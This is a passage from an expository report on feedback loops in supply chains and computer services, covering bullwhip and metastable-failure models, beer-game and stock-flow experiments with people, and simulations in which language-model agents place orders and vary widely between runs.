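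Repairing the original fault doesn't end the overload. To end it, operators can turn clients away until fewer than 500 new requests arrive each second, raise the capacity above 1,400, or restart the service to empty the queue. Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, point to another remedy: answering first attempts before repeated ones. In the example, the service would answer all 700 new requests promptly, so those clients would have no reason to retry, and it would use its remaining capacity for the backlog. The overload therefore persists partly because of the order in which the service handles requests, and extra machines may be unnecessary.

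### How often it happens and how narrow the margin is

Huang and colleagues searched more than 600 public incident reports and identified 21 metastable failures, at large cloud companies and smaller ones. They added one from inside Twitter. Repeated requests sustained more than half of the 21. Engineers' errors, such as faulty configurations and undetected bugs, made up about 45% of the triggers, and many incidents had more than one trigger. The outages most commonly lasted 4 to 10 hours, and the longest lasted over three days. At least 4 of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services in a decade were metastable. (Amazon's recovery in October 2025 also stalled under an overload.)

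The survey is good evidence that these failures happen in many organisations and can be severe, but poor evidence of how often they happen, because companies mainly publish reports on serious outages. Many reports also lack detail, so Huang and colleagues had to use their judgement and marked several of the 21 cases as only plausible.

Their experiments show that a slightly larger or longer disturbance can make a database collapse instead of recover. They sent about 6,200 requests a second to a database with three replicas and temporarily cut the main replica's processing power. The database recovered from a 78% cut lasting ten seconds. After an 80% cut of the same length, it never recovered, and useful work fell by about 90%. It did recover from an 80% cut lasting nine seconds, and from a ten-second 80% cut when the normal load was 30% lower. An engineer who had seen the database survive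 the 78% cut would have had little reason to expect the collapse at 80%.

Twitter's engineers had plenty of data but still struggled to diagnose a feedback loop in a core service. During a load test on a busy day, the service's queue grew. The longer queue gave the program's automatic memory clean-up more to do, which slowed the service and made the queue grow further. Operators cut the load back to its level before the test, but the share of successful requests kept falling, and they had to restart the service. Similar incidents had happened many times. Engineers variously attributed them to a slow supporting service, bad memory settings or too few servers, and adjusted whichever they had noticed. Each change made the service less vulnerable, but none of these diagnoses described the whole loop. Facebook's *Solving the mystery of link imbalance* describes another metastable failure, in the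 network connections inside its data centres, that its engineers could not explain for more than two years.

### What the two models have in common

In both models, components react to old information. The supplier's target depends on orders from past weeks, and the client sends its request again because it can't tell a slow answer from a lost one. Each reaction makes sense locally but creates more work for another component. Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues define a metastable fault as a cycle in which components that would each settle down on their own keep disturbing one another. In a blog post, Brooker (2021) praised the paper by Bronson and colleagues but objected that it overstated its novelty, since such problems were already well known in control engineering and operations research. The bullwhip models also come from operations research.

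In the model by Chen and colleagues, the extra 20 bottles cause wild orders for 16 weeks and then have no further effect. Suppliers in the model always deliver on time, so large orders never cause delays that would change later orders. An overload, by contrast, can last indefinitely, because late answers cause repeated requests, which cause more late answers. *Modeling Metastability* (Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues, 2025) proved for a simple class of systems that a metastable state requires a feedback cycle of this kind.

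They also showed that a cycle alone is not enough to sustain a backlog. An ordinary queue has a cycle, because the number of requests waiting now affects the number waiting later, but it always empties once requests stop arriving. In one of their models, a server handles three requests per round, and clients send up to three copies per round when more than four requests are waiting. A burst of eight requests clears, but after a burst of ten, the queue settles at seven. Three requests then leave and three copies arrive in every round, even if customers send no new requests.

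A supply chain can also have such a loop. Large orders can cause a shortage, which makes shops order even more, as in the second cause described by Lee and colleagues. The formula of Chen and colleagues assumes fixed lead times, which rules out this loop, so it could badly underestimate what happens in a real shortage.

The models also require different kinds of prediction. Doubling a disturbance in the bullwhip model doubles the response, so a planner who knows *L* and *p* can estimate the swings in advance. A metastable failure has a threshold, so it is hard to predict from small disturbances what a slightly larger one will do. For their simple systems, Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues describe a procedure that finds every metastable state, but it has to go through combinations of queue lengths, and the number of combinations grows as quickly as the number of joint states in any other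 system. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more practical combination of queueing formulas, simulations and imitation services, which engineers use in turn to estimate when a service becomes vulnerable.

Examining one component helps only a little in either case. A firm can calculate its ratio of 2.5 from its own rule, but the fourth firm can't tell from the orders it receives whether customer demand is volatile or the three firms before it have amplified a single week of high sales. In the overloaded service, the server's log shows 1,000 answers a second, as designed, and the client's code contains a reasonable rule for lost messages. To find the cause, somebody has to compare the log with the code and notice that the answers arrive after the clients have stopped waiting for them.

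### What the models leave out

The formula of Chen and colleagues covers only forecasting and lead times for one product, and leaves out batches, promotions and limited factory capacity. The model by Huang and colleagues reduces a service to its load and capacity. Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues criticise this approach for describing symptoms instead of causes and for missing failures that don't look like overloads. They studied an incident at a large gaming platform in which the number of active servers kept rising and falling. Neither the formula nor the model covers the fault with the 160 bottles of shampoo, because it needs only bad timing and no amplification.

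Both models also assume that the components follow fixed rules. But a planner who sees absurd orders may call the customer, and an AI agent may change its reasoning from one order to the next. Agents can also behave differently in repeated runs of the same supply chain, and the formulas don't cover the growth of those differences, which is called the agent bullwhip. Agents could add to overloads too, because they try again whenever a database rejects an order as out of date, and each retry adds work to a system that may already be too busy.

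## Experiments with people in the laboratory and the workplace

Unlike the components in the bullwhip and overload models, people can depart from a fixed rule. A planner who understands the delays in a supply chain could keep orders steady where a simple rule would make them swing, and a merchant who knows that a competitor has just closed could correct a forecast. Researchers have tested how often people make such improvements, mostly with students in classrooms and occasionally with employees at work.

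### The beer game

MIT developed the beer game to teach management students how supply chains behave. *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987) describes the rules. A team of four players manages a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory, one each. Each simulated week, every player receives beer from the supplier, receives an order from the customer and ships as much as possible. The player's only decision is how much beer to order. A case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and a case owed to a customer costs $1. Beer arrives about four weeks after a player orders it (three at the factory), or later if the supplier has run out. Players may not talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what the public buys.

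Every player starts with 12 cases and a steady flow of 4 cases a week. In week 5, customer demand rises to 8 cases a week and stays there until the game ends, after about 36 weeks. Each player bets $1, and the team with the lowest total cost wins the pot. The game mainly applies one of the four tests of understanding, whether people can choose an intervention that works, because each order is an attempt to bring stock back to a sensible level.

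Sterman collected 48 games over four years and analysed the 11 with reliable records. The 44 players were MIT students and business executives. The discarded games tended to have slightly higher costs, so the sample favours people who played well. The average team still spent $2,028. Sterman then used a computer to find the best settings for a simple ordering rule that used only information available to the players. A team using the rule with those settings would have spent $204.

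On average, retailers' orders peaked at 15 cases a week, wholesalers' at 19, distributors' at 27 and factories' at 32, four times the most that customers bought in any week. Players typically ran out of beer first and later had far too much.

One equation accounted for about 70% of the variation in a typical player's orders:

order = expected demand + *a* × (target − stock − *b* × goods on order)

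Here *a* is the share of the shortfall that the player tries to make up each week, and *b* is the share of the goods on order that the player takes into account. The best value for both is 1. The average player had an *a* of 0.26 and a *b* of 0.34, and so ignored about two-thirds of the beer already on order.

Suppose a factory manager is 30 cases short, orders two-thirds of the shortfall each week on top of normal demand, and waits three weeks for delivery. If the manager counts the goods already on order, the extra orders are 20 cases, then 7, then 2, which nearly fills the gap. If the manager ignores them, the shortfall still looks like 30 every week, so the extra orders are 20 each week and total 60 cases, twice as many as needed. One of Sterman's players did almost exactly this. The distributor's orders to that factory rose from 4 to 20 cases a week, the factory's own orders rose to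 50, and its stock later reached 69.

Replenishment software like Alibaba's has a *b* of 1, so it doesn't make this mistake as long as its records are right.

After each game, Sterman asked the players to sketch what customers had bought. Most drew a wave that rose from 4 cases a week to a peak of between 12 and 40, then fell to between 0 and 12. They blamed the customers for their losses and thought better forecasts would have helped, and few mentioned their own orders.

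This is a hard test of whether people can explain a past event, because three of the four players never saw customer demand, and a wave of orders from a neighbour looks the same whatever caused it. But the players did have a written record of their own beer orders, and a player who ignored that record would have done badly even with a perfect forecast.

Sterman finds it implausible that managers in real firms forget their own orders. He suggests the same problem arises across whole markets, because each firm knows what it has ordered or is building but not what its competitors have. American production from 1947 to 1987 resembled the game's results, in that output of materials varied by about 10% around its trend and output of consumer goods by about 6%. This is weak evidence for his explanation, since batching, shortages and the other causes Lee and colleagues identified would produce the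 same pattern.

### When players know the demand

Sterman's players could not know whether demand would change again, and reacting to a possible trend can be rational. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, ruled out this explanation. They told 44 business students at the University of Minnesota that customers would buy between 0 and 8 cases each week, with every number equally likely, and left this written on the board. Prices were constant, the factory had unlimited capacity, and small orders carried no penalty, so none of the four causes of the bullwhip effect applied. Once stock had reached the right level, the best policy was to pass on each order unchanged. Players earned $5 plus up to $20, depending on their team's costs over 48 weeks.

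Orders still became more variable at 27 of the 33 links between neighbouring players (82%). The variance of factory orders was 5.4 times that of retail orders, almost the same as the 5.5 in Sterman's games. The average student ordered 0.24 fewer cases for each extra case in stock, but only 0.03 fewer for each extra case on order. The best policy would have been to order one fewer case for each extra case of either kind. All 44 students gave less weight to goods on order than to goods in stock.

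Croson and Donohue then gave another 44 students a live chart of the stock held by all four players on their team. Of these students, 42 still gave too little weight to goods on order, and orders became more variable at 69% of the links. But the variance of orders fell by about half for distributors, by 37% for factories, and by less than 10% for retailers and wholesalers. Croson and Donohue infer that the chart helped players near the factory anticipate their customers' orders. If so, the chart improved their predictions of other people's orders without correcting the mistake in their own.

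The benefit of the chart is less certain than the swings. *Replication Report for "Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect"* (Katok and Hyndman, 2023) describes a repeat of the comparison with 260 students at the University of Texas at Dallas and 224 at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. At both universities, the typical player who saw the chart placed steadier orders. The difference was statistically significant at Wisconsin (p = 0.048) but not at Dallas (p = 0.221), so Katok and Hyndman call it a partial replication. The pandemic forced some Dallas students to play from home, and a few players at both sites placed absurdly large orders, which makes the averages nearly useless. The original result was also borderline. Croson and Donohue printed a p-value of 0.028, but Katok and Hyndman give it as 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The replication did not retest whether orders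 grow along the chain.

These players were students, so their results may not apply to working managers. Croson and Donohue reply that business students go on to become inventory managers, but managers have had years of practice that students lack. Their informal session with logistics professionals answers the objection better. Of the 16 professionals whose results they kept, 15 gave too little weight to goods on order. Their orders swung less than the students', though, with a variance at the factory about 2.3 times that at the retailer, less than half the students' ratio. Many of the professionals already knew the game, and nobody paid them, so we can't tell from the session whether experience on the job had improved their ordering.

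Fu and Gonzalez ran two experiments in which people played the game repeatedly, and found that performance improved significantly, contrary to earlier results. This counts against the view that people can't learn to manage delays. But players who repeat a game soon see the results of their orders, under the same rules, while a planner at a real company may wait weeks for a delivery, and by then prices, suppliers and demand may have changed. Sterman adds that people who blame their customers have little reason to examine their own decisions, however much experience they get.

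An anonymous referee of Croson and Donohue's paper concluded that the results favour automatic ordering. That seems right for the arithmetic of goods on order. People would still have to check the software, which requires understanding how stocks change over time.

### Reading a total from what goes in and out

Even without delays, suppliers or other players, many people misjudge how a stock changes. In *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008) gave 173 MIT graduate students, all of whom had taken calculus, a graph of how many people entered and left a department store each minute for 30 minutes. The exercise tests prediction in a very simple system, where a person sees both flows and has to work out the total.

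Almost everyone could read the graph, with 96% correctly naming the minute when the most people entered the store and 95% the minute when the most left. But only 44% could tell when the most people were in the store, and only 31% could tell when the fewest were.

Neither answer requires any calculation. The number of people inside rises as long as more enter than leave, so it peaks where the two lines cross, at minute 13. After that, the store loses about twice as many people as it had gained, so it is emptiest at the end. The most common wrong answer for the fullest moment, which 29% of the students gave, was minute 8, when entries exceeded exits by the most. Cronin and colleagues call this the correlation heuristic, in which people expect a total to have the same shape as the flow that feeds it.

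The same mistake could mislead someone watching an overloaded computer service that receives 1,400 requests a second and answers 1,000. If incoming requests fell to 1,100 a second, a graph of traffic would show a clear improvement, but the queue would still grow by 100 requests a second.

Cronin and colleagues tried to make the task easier for other students from the same MIT course by shortening the period to 12 minutes and presenting the numbers in different forms.

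| Version | Students | Right about the fullest moment | Right about the emptiest moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original line graph, 30 minutes | 173 | 44% | 31% |
| Line graph, 12 minutes | 63 | 52% | 41% |
| Bar graph, 12 minutes | 64 | 69% | 55% |
| Table, 12 minutes | 78 | 54% | 45% |
| Written description, 12 minutes | 59 | 47% | 42% |

The bar graph may have helped a little, but its advantage over the line graph could be due to chance. Changing the story to water in a bathtub or the distance between two cars made no detectable difference among 47 students at Carnegie Mellon University, but the groups were so small that the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

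At George Mason University, 32 students could leave a one-hour session as soon as they had every answer right. On their first attempt, 16% identified the fullest moment, compared with 19% of a group without this incentive. After six attempts, 81% had identified it, but some may have done so by ruling out wrong answers.

*Stock-flow failure can be explained by task format* objects that graphs may have hidden what people understood. The results for the table and the written description count against this, as does another exercise. In it, 37 students saw a graph of 10 people entering a store and 5 leaving every minute, and had to write down how many were inside after each minute. Nearly half got it wrong, and most of those wrote 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 instead of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25. They had evidently read the graph, since they had subtracted one flow from the other, but they didn't add up the results.

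In the last experiment, 282 MIT students drew, without any figures, how the number of people in the store would change. Overall, 54% drew the right shape. Of the wrong drawings, 71% copied the shape of the inflow or of the difference between the flows. The share of students who drew the right shape ranged from 83% when both flows were constant to 19% when the inflow followed an S-shaped curve.

These students had much stronger mathematical training than most people, so the general public would probably do worse. A company can avoid much of the difficulty by displaying the total, as warehouse software does for stock and a good monitoring screen does for queue length. People still have to predict the total when they consider a change, such as cutting deliveries by a fifth.

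### How many variables a person can consider at once

A supply chain involves thousands of variables. In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), Halford and colleagues looked for the point at which people can no longer see how variables combine. They showed participants bar charts with incomplete descriptions, which the participants had to complete correctly. All 30 participants were academics with experience of this kind of data.

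The difficulty of the problems depended on how many variables interacted. For example, a price cut may raise shampoo sales more in summer than in winter, so two variables interact. If that seasonal difference is larger in cities than in villages, three variables interact. If the contrast between cities and villages is also stronger for large bottles, there are four. The problems made it hard to deal with the variables one at a time. People were significantly slower and less accurate with four-way interactions than with three-way ones, and with five-way interactions they did no better than chance.

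Confidence fell as well, according to the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005). One participant said of the four-way problems that "everything fell apart and I had to go back". Halford warned that an overloaded worker may switch to a simplified version of a task that doesn't take everything into account, particularly under time pressure. His claim that people could not understand a world with five dimensions goes too far, because mathematicians routinely reason about such spaces using notation. The experiment measured what people can consider at once and provides little evidence about what they can work out in stages.

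*Planning Following Stroke* describes two ways around the limit. People can split a task into steps, or merge several variables into one. For example, a driver who reads a speedometer treats speed as a single number and doesn't think about distance and time. While the variables are merged, people can't see the relationships between them, so the driver can't tell from the speedometer how speed would change if the journey took longer.

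Both methods work for the two ordering agents and the 160 bottles of shampoo. Instead of going through the possible sequences of the agents' four steps, an engineer can check whether the agent that recorded its order last had read the stock before the other agent recorded its order. If so, the last order is a duplicate. Merging variables can also hide the fault, because total stock combines both agents' orders into one number, and a manager who sees only that number cannot tell that the orders overlapped.

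Merging variables loses little information in Simon's nearly decomposable systems, but it leaves out important interactions when parts affect each other quickly and strongly. The limit of about four variables therefore seems most serious for faults that involve several components. The evidence for the exact number is thin because it comes from 30 people and one kind of puzzle.

### Overrating one's own explanations

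People also tend to think they can explain more than they can. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the standard experiment, which Rozenblit and Keil published in 2002. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood how 48 things work, such as zips and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again.

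People rated their own understanding lower after trying to explain, by about half a standard deviation in two of the original studies. The drop was larger for mechanisms than for facts (such as capital cities), film plots or procedures (such as cooking pasta). Researchers have since found the same effect in children and experts, and for the consequences of government policies. Graduates overrate their explanations of subjects they studied, but not of everyday topics, so a specialist's confidence about a database or supply chain may be no more reliable than a beginner's.

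The experiment supports the warning by Zhu and colleagues about confidence, at least for people who haven't yet tried to write down an explanation, but it doesn't directly measure performance on any of the four tests of understanding.

It is less clear why people overrate their understanding. Gaviria and Corredor asked 262 students in Colombia to rate their understanding of events in the country's history. Some had to remember patterns of dots and syllables at the same time, to make careful thought harder. This had no direct effect on how much they overrated themselves. In a later, exploratory analysis, people who did worse on the memory task overrated themselves more. This result is only suggestive, because the analysis did not test a prediction made in advance.

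*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* offers the further explanation that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts work. That would be an easy mistake with ordering software. A planner can set targets, read forecasts and approve orders without ever having to consider what happens when two agents read the same record. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that AI could make the illusion worse, because people may think they know whatever they can easily look up. This is a reasonable conjecture, and companies could test it by asking staff to explain a system before and after they get an AI assistant.

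### Showing people the model

If people overrate their understanding of software, a company might show them how it works. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) describes a series of experiments that tested this approach with 3,800 people. Participants saw a model's estimates of New York apartment prices. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and participants either saw its formula or did not.

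People who saw a formula with only two facts were better at predicting what the model would estimate, but they did not follow its estimates more closely. When the model made a large mistake, people who could see the formula were worse at correcting it than people who could not, apparently because the extra detail distracted them. Guessing apartment prices online is very different from managing stock, and people who use the same model every day may learn to ignore the detail. Even so, a company can't assume that staff who can predict a program's output will also catch its errors.

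Transparency doesn't reliably make people take an algorithm's advice either. In *The Risk of Algorithm Transparency*, Lehmann and colleagues (2022) found that the effect of transparency depends on how complex the algorithm is.

### Overruling software at work

Field experiments avoid artificial tasks because employees make real decisions and the company measures the results in money. They show whether people choose interventions that work, but little about why.

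Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) studied a car parts retailer whose merchants could override a program's decisions about which products to stock. Overall, the overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. The overrides increased profitability for products whose sales were still growing, but reduced it for established ones. This is probably because the program learns from past sales. It has years of sales data for an established part, so a merchant can add little. A newer part has a short sales history, so a merchant's knowledge of which cars are reaching the age for repairs may be more useful than the data.

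At Alibaba's warehouses, software tells workers which box to use for each order and how to pack it. Sun and colleagues (2022) report in *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* that workers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages. Sometimes they had information the software lacked and a better solution. In other cases the prescribed packing was too difficult or too much trouble, and they took a larger box, which used extra time and material.

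Sun and colleagues trained a model to predict which packages workers would move to a larger box, and changed the instructions for those packages in advance instead of trying to make the workers more obedient. In a randomised experiment, this reduced the share of these packages that workers moved to a larger box from 29.5% to 23.8%, and the average time to pack them by 4.5%.

In both companies, people helped when they had information that the software lacked, and cost money when they replaced a good instruction with a guess or a shortcut. A company could therefore allow overrides for new products, for example, but ask for a reason when someone overrides a long-established forecast. Overrides need more caution in ordering than in packing, because a larger box affects only one package, while a larger order also increases the demand its supplier faces. A merchant's override can start a swing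 in orders further up the chain even if it raises the shop's own profit.

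## Simulated supply chains run by AI agents

Employees occasionally override the rule that ordering software follows, but an AI agent that places every order replaces that rule and may reason differently from one order to the next. Researchers study such agents by having language models play the beer game and similar simulations in place of people. They can rerun a game with the same players, instructions and customer demand, which is impossible with people. The results often differ so much that one game is a poor predictor of the next.

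### The beer game with AI players

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026), Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues gave each of four agents one position in the beer game. Every week, each agent received figures such as its stock, the cases it owed and its customer's latest order, and replied with a number of cases to buy. Customer demand rose from 4 to 8 cases a week, as in Sterman's games. All four agents ran on the same model, and Long and colleagues repeated the game 30 times.

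The human benchmark was student teams at Georgia Tech, who spent 3,207 on average in a 20-week game. Agents running on Qwen, a small model that anyone can download, spent 728. With a spending limit and access to current customer demand, they spent 652, which is 80% less than the students. (The paper's text calls this model Qwen-3 4B, but its table of 20-week results lists Qwen2.5 3B.) Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini spent 2,142, and agents on the older GPT-4o mini spent 7,093.

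The students' average spending is a weak benchmark because 4 of the 11 teams did very badly and raised it. The median team spent 1,735, less than GPT-5 mini without any help, and the best team spent 695.50, nearly as little as the best agents.

The agents' averages also hide large differences between repeats. In 25-week games without a spending limit or shared data, the results were:

| Model | Average cost | Worst of 30 runs | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
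|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |

A company that ran GPT-5 mini twice without changing anything might see a cost of 3,000 the first time and 8,644 the second. Costs varied even more among the student teams, from 1,582.50 to 14,755 across the six 25-week teams that counted. But each team had different people, while the agents all used the same model with the same instructions.

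### Agent bullwhip

Differences between repeats were barely visible in the retailer's orders and largest at the distributor and the factory. They also grew as the game went on. Long and colleagues call this growth agent bullwhip, and measure it along the chain with a ratio:

agent bullwhip ratio = variance of a firm's order between runs / variance of its customer's order between runs

Both variances are calculated across runs for the same week. Suppose that in week 10 of four runs, the retailer orders 7, 8, 8 and 9 cases. The average is 8, so the variance is (1 + 0 + 0 + 1)/4 = 0.5. If the wholesaler orders 6, 8, 8 and 10 cases that week, its variance is 2, and the ratio of its variance to the retailer's is 2/0.5 = 4. Any ratio above 1 counts as agent bullwhip. A second ratio compares one firm's variance in a given week with its variance the week before.

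The classical bullwhip effect concerns swings from week to week within one run, so either effect can occur without the other. The ordering rule that Chen and colleagues analysed produces orders that swing widely, but it has no agent bullwhip because the same demand always produces the same orders.

When demand also varies, an order can differ between runs for two reasons, and Long and colleagues separate them with a standard identity:

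total variance = variance of the average order across demand sequences + average variance between repeats of the same sequence

Suppose demand is equally likely to be quiet or busy, and the factory's order in week 15 averages 10 cases in quiet games and 20 in busy ones. The demand-driven part of the variance is 25. If the variance between repeats is 16 in quiet games and 36 in busy ones, the decision-driven part is the average of the two, 26, and the total is 51. Sharing sales data and smoothing forecasts mainly reduce the demand-driven part. To isolate the decision-driven part, Long and colleagues held demand at 4 cases in every week of every run. The agents' orders still differed between runs, and the differences grew towards the factory and over time.

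A simplified mathematical model shows how small inconsistencies could do this. Each firm forecasts demand and orders enough to reach a target, which also varies slightly at random. If the target covers three weeks and the forecast gives the latest order a weight of 0.2, each firm multiplies the variance of the orders it receives by at least 2.6. If the random part of every target has a variance of 1, the variance of orders between runs is at least 2 at the retailer, 7 at the wholesaler, 21 at the distributor and 56 at the factory. A typical error of one case in each target therefore leads to a typical difference of at least seven cases in the factory's order.

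### Votes, spending caps, shared data and training

Long and colleagues tried to reduce the differences between runs by asking the model for each order several times and using the most common answer. This should have helped if the differences came from random variation in each answer, but the runs still differed widely in tests with 10 and with 100 answers per order. Taking the median gave similar results. They conclude that the model has no stable ordering policy, because it overreacts to shortages and neglects goods on order, and that more answers repeat the same faulty reasoning.

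That can't be the whole explanation, since an agent that always made the same mistake would place the same order every time. Perhaps the agents' orders are also very sensitive to small differences in their circumstances. If a difference of one case in stock remains after the vote and leads to a very different order, the next vote will start from a different situation and reliably produce a different answer.

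A cap on each agent's total spending worked better. It cut Qwen's average cost in the 25-week game by 22%, its worst cost by 45%, and the standard deviation from 26% of the average to 12%. Long and colleagues set the cap at twice total customer demand, but a real company would have to guess that demand, and a cap set too low would stop an agent from responding to a genuine rise in sales. The cap makes an agent's behaviour more predictable but doesn't make its reasoning any clearer.

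Telling every agent what customers had bought that week reduced costs by 7% to 38%, depending on the model. A five-week history of demand with an analysis of its volatility helped GPT-4o mini, but the more advanced models did worse with it than with current demand alone. Figures on stock and goods on order helped little and often made the swings larger.

Further training had the largest effect. Qwen played many simulated games, and the training reinforced decisions that led to lower costs than those made from the same position in other games. A single model learned from all four positions. When tested on a demand pattern it had not trained on, its average cost fell from 1,585 to 952 and its worst from 2,847 to 1,353. But when Long and colleagues trained a separate model for each firm on that firm's own costs, the chain did worse than with no training. This matters for real supply chains because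 independent companies would probably each train or adjust their own agents.

### Reruns that changed the conclusion

*MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) adapts a classroom game about factory management. A retailer, a distributor, a factory and a supplier trade for 12 periods, and customers buy about 12 units per period. In half of the games, a fire stops the supplier's production for three periods. Three small models each played three demand sequences with and without the fire, making 288 decisions per model. Amar measured the classical bullwhip ratio, which is the variance of a company's orders divided by the variance of customer demand.

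She then reran the games for two of the models, changing only some technical limits. The table shows both results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna in the games with a fire.

| Demand sequence | Retailer | Distributor | Factory | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0, then 13.6 | 10.5, then 65.2 | 88.6, then 132.6 | 8.0, then 134.2 |
| 2 | 6.3, then 8.5 | 5.9, then 36.6 | 6.9, then 113.4 | 6.6, then 94.2 |
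| 3 | 14.2, then 14.3 | 14.2, then 13.7 | 83.1, then 52.2 | 94.2, then 28.0 |

The retailer's ratio hardly changed, but the factory's rose from 6.9 to 113.4 on the second sequence. This fits the pattern Long and colleagues found, with a newer model and different rules.

The reruns also changed the apparent effect of the fire. In the second set of games, the fire seemed to multiply the factory's ratio by about six, from 17.1 to 99.4. In the first set, the ratio was 63.6 without the fire and 59.5 with it, so the fire seemed to make no difference. A manager who had seen only one set would have had a confident explanation and no sign that it was unreliable. Amar concludes that three demand sequences are far too few for such claims. Both models, however, amplified demand in both sets.

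Some of the first results were wrong because requests to the models had failed. In the first set, 22 of 288 requests to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed, mostly because the answer hit a length limit, and 8 requests to Luna failed because Amar's program sent too many per minute. The simulation recorded each failure as an order for zero units and as a broken rule, so anyone reading the order log would have thought the agent had chosen to buy nothing. Even with a limit three times as high, DeepSeek used it all on hidden reasoning seven times without giving an answer. None of the failures affected the games in the table. Amar now records failed requests separately from decisions, and any company running such agents could do the same.

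### One stronger agent in a weaker chain

Real companies would use agents of different quality. Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, tested such mixes in the beer game with two weaker models, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1, and a stronger relative of each, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5. A chain had four weak agents, four strong ones, or three weak ones and a strong one in any of the four positions. Each arrangement played 32 games of 20 weeks, with customers buying between 0 and 8 cases at random.

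Replacing four weak agents with four strong ones cut the total cost from 751 to 487 for DeepSeek and from 642 to 567 for GPT. But replacing only the wholesaler, distributor or factory agent made orders more variable and raised the total cost, even though that agent's own costs fell. A single strong agent helped only at the retailer, and only somewhat. Jiang and colleagues explain that an agent further up the chain sees distorted orders, and a more capable agent responds to the distortion more strongly. A manager who tested the agents one at a time would therefore choose the wrong intervention.

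Letting every agent see the stock and unfilled orders of all four firms reduced the variance in every arrangement. This seems to contradict Long and colleagues, who found that stock figures often made matters worse, but the two studies used different models and instructions. When Jiang and colleagues shared the figures, they also told the agents to make "globally optimal decisions", so part of the improvement may come from that instruction.

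They also report that the agents were much less erratic than human teams. This is true of the averages, but a few absurd orders inflated the students' averages, and the medians overlap. When figures were not shared, the median variance was between 12 and 23 for the agents and between 20 and 31 for students at two universities. In any case, simulated agents are not a reliable way to estimate how much a company's own staff would vary. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) gave language models the tasks from nine published experiments on operations management. The models usually reproduced the direction of an effect but often not the spread of people's answers. Those models were older, and none was a dedicated reasoning model. Asking them to reason step by step brought the spread closer to people's in some experiments and further from it in others.

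### A warning that raises costs

The agents discussed so far mostly responded to numbers. A language model can also read a weather warning, which a traditional ordering rule can't. In *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026) simulated a supply chain with a port between an overseas factory and an importer, who supplies a wholesaler and a retailer. On day 11, all four firms learn that a typhoon has a 50% chance of closing the port for three days. On day 15, an update raises the chance to 70% or lowers it to 30%, and on day 17 the port closes or stays open. Four language models each played the same 10 demand sequences with and without the warning, alongside scripted rules.

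To make the comparison fair, Joo and colleagues reused an agent's recorded answer whenever the agent received exactly the same prompt. As a result, two versions of a game stayed identical until a warning made them differ.

The best scripted rule added a small reserve at the importer only. With that rule, the warning lowered the chain's expected cost by 7.8, from a normal cost of about 593. The table compares the agents with a scripted rule whose reserve at the importer equals the full expected shortage. Extra orders are those placed during the warning when the update raised the chance to 70%.

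| Chain | Extra units ordered | Effect of the warning on expected cost | Stated reasons that mention the typhoon or the port |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted rule | 14.0 | −2.0 | none given |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 12.5 | +17.0 | 97% at the importer, about half elsewhere |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 25.7 | +26.3 | 74% to 97% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46.8 | +61.9 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 33.1 | +169.4 | 100% |

The increases for Terra and Sol could be due to chance, but Opus and Sonnet did worse with the warning on all 10 demand sequences. On average, the warning didn't help any model, even when the port did close.

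In normal weather, all four models' orders varied less than customer demand at every firm, so AI agents don't always cause a bullwhip effect. The models were larger than Amar's and knew the range of customer demand. Their chains still cost 4% to 77% more than chains run by the scripted rule, mainly because the most expensive chains held too much stock.

### How far the simulations are from real supply chains

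Each chain is a single line of four firms trading one product for 12 to 40 rounds. Long and colleagues and Amar used small models, and Joo and colleagues used larger ones with little reasoning. None included a real supplier who could question an absurd order or a buyer who could go elsewhere, and either might make orders more stable. Real chains can also be longer, which lets differences grow further, and real agents may lack reliable stock records. The sizes of these effects therefore can't be applied to a real company. The direction of the effects is more credible for agents that order without supervision, because run-to-run differences appeared with different models, rules and demand.

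Runs of the same model can also differ when the simulation has no supply chain. In *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026), one agent runs an online export shop against scripted competitors. Across 15 models with 10 runs each, differences between runs of the same model accounted for 35% of the variation in final wealth.

### Stated reasons and actual orders

Most of these agents give a reason with each decision, and the typhoon experiment provides some evidence that reading these reasons helps a planner understand the agents. Terra's retailer and wholesaler mentioned the danger in only about half of their reasons and ordered about one extra unit each. Those of Opus and Sonnet always mentioned it and ordered between 5 and 10 extra units each. But the mentions don't reveal the size of the response or its cost. The warning cost Sonnet's chain almost three times as much as Opus's, although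 every reason from both models mentioned the danger.

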